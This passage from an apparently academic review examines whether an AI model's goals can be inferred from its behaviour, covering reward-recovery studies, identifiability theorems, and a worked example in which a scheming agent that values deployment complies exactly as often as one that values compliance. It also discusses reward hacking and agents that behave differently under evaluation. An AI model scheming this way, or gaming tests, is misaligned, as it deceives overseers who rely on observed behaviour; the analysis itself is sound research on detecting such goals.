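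The smaller Pythia model shows the same ambiguity. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well, but some mostly gave high scores to harmless text while others mostly penalised toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because each reward might reflect a different human preference. But all eight came from one training run, so their differences are not evidence about differences between people.

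Bou and colleagues represent the uncertainty by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, start with a normal prior for the weights, and update the distribution over five rounds of data. A model retrained with the reward from the first round produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. Models retrained with rewards from later rounds produced fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

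Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, a measure of its volume, and report that this falls from −196 with one round to −897 with five. An important difference can still be unresolved when the volume is smaller. Suppose two features always have the same value. The data then determine the sum of their weights but contain no information about the difference. If each weight has prior variance 1 and the data add 99 to every entry of the inverse covariance matrix, the difference still has variance 2. But their approximation treats the weights as independent, so it would give each weight a variance of 0.01 and the difference a variance of 0.02. The log-determinant would fall from 0 to about −9.2, wrongly suggesting that the data had settled both weights.

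These studies are good tests of whether a method can recover a reward that researchers know was used. They are weaker evidence about an unfamiliar model's goals, because their assumptions restrict the possible answers. Each recovers a reward that explains how training changed a model, which may leave out goals the model had before. Beigi and colleagues also need about 100 to 500 examples of a kind of reward hacking to find the features associated with it, so their method is less useful for kinds that nobody has anticipated.

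### Differences that behaviour in one environment cannot reveal

The identifiability theorems don't need premise 3, because they hold for every reward, but they do require a model of how the agent chooses. Given such a model, they identify which differences between goals cannot be inferred from any amount of behaviour in one environment. For an optimal agent, these include any difference between rewards that make the same policy uniquely optimal. For a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent, these are the differences that come from potential shaping or from redistributing reward over next states.

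A schemer and an agent that values compliance can have rewards that differ only by potential shaping. In a relabelled version of the stop-or-wait problem, the agent can refuse an instruction or comply, and complying leads to deployment. The agent that values compliance gets a reward of 1 for complying, while the schemer gets nothing for complying but 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for deployment. At γ = 0.9, complying is better than refusing by exactly 1 under both rewards, so an entropy-regularised agent with a bonus of weight 1 complies 73.1% of the time under either.

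A change to the environment can separate the two goals. If complying no longer leads to deployment, an agent that values compliance still complies 73.1% of the time, while one that values deployment complies 50% of the time. But an agent that believes compliance still leads to deployment will act as before under either goal. The transition probabilities in the identifiability theorems must therefore be the ones the agent uses to choose, and an evaluator may not know them.

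*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that finite tests may not determine whether an agent is aligned if it responds to signs of evaluation. The result depends mainly on the assumption that some of the possible explanations agree on everything tested but differ elsewhere. In a finite MDP, this assumption holds when the tests never reach some state and the candidate rewards there lead to different actions without affecting choices in the tested states.

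Uncertainty about how the agent makes decisions adds to the ambiguity. An agent that maximises r behaves like one that minimises −r, so an observer who allows for both cannot recover even the sign of the reward. The observer can dismiss the minimiser as implausible, but only by assuming something about what agents are like, since both agents behave the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning the reward and the decision rule together from the same data.
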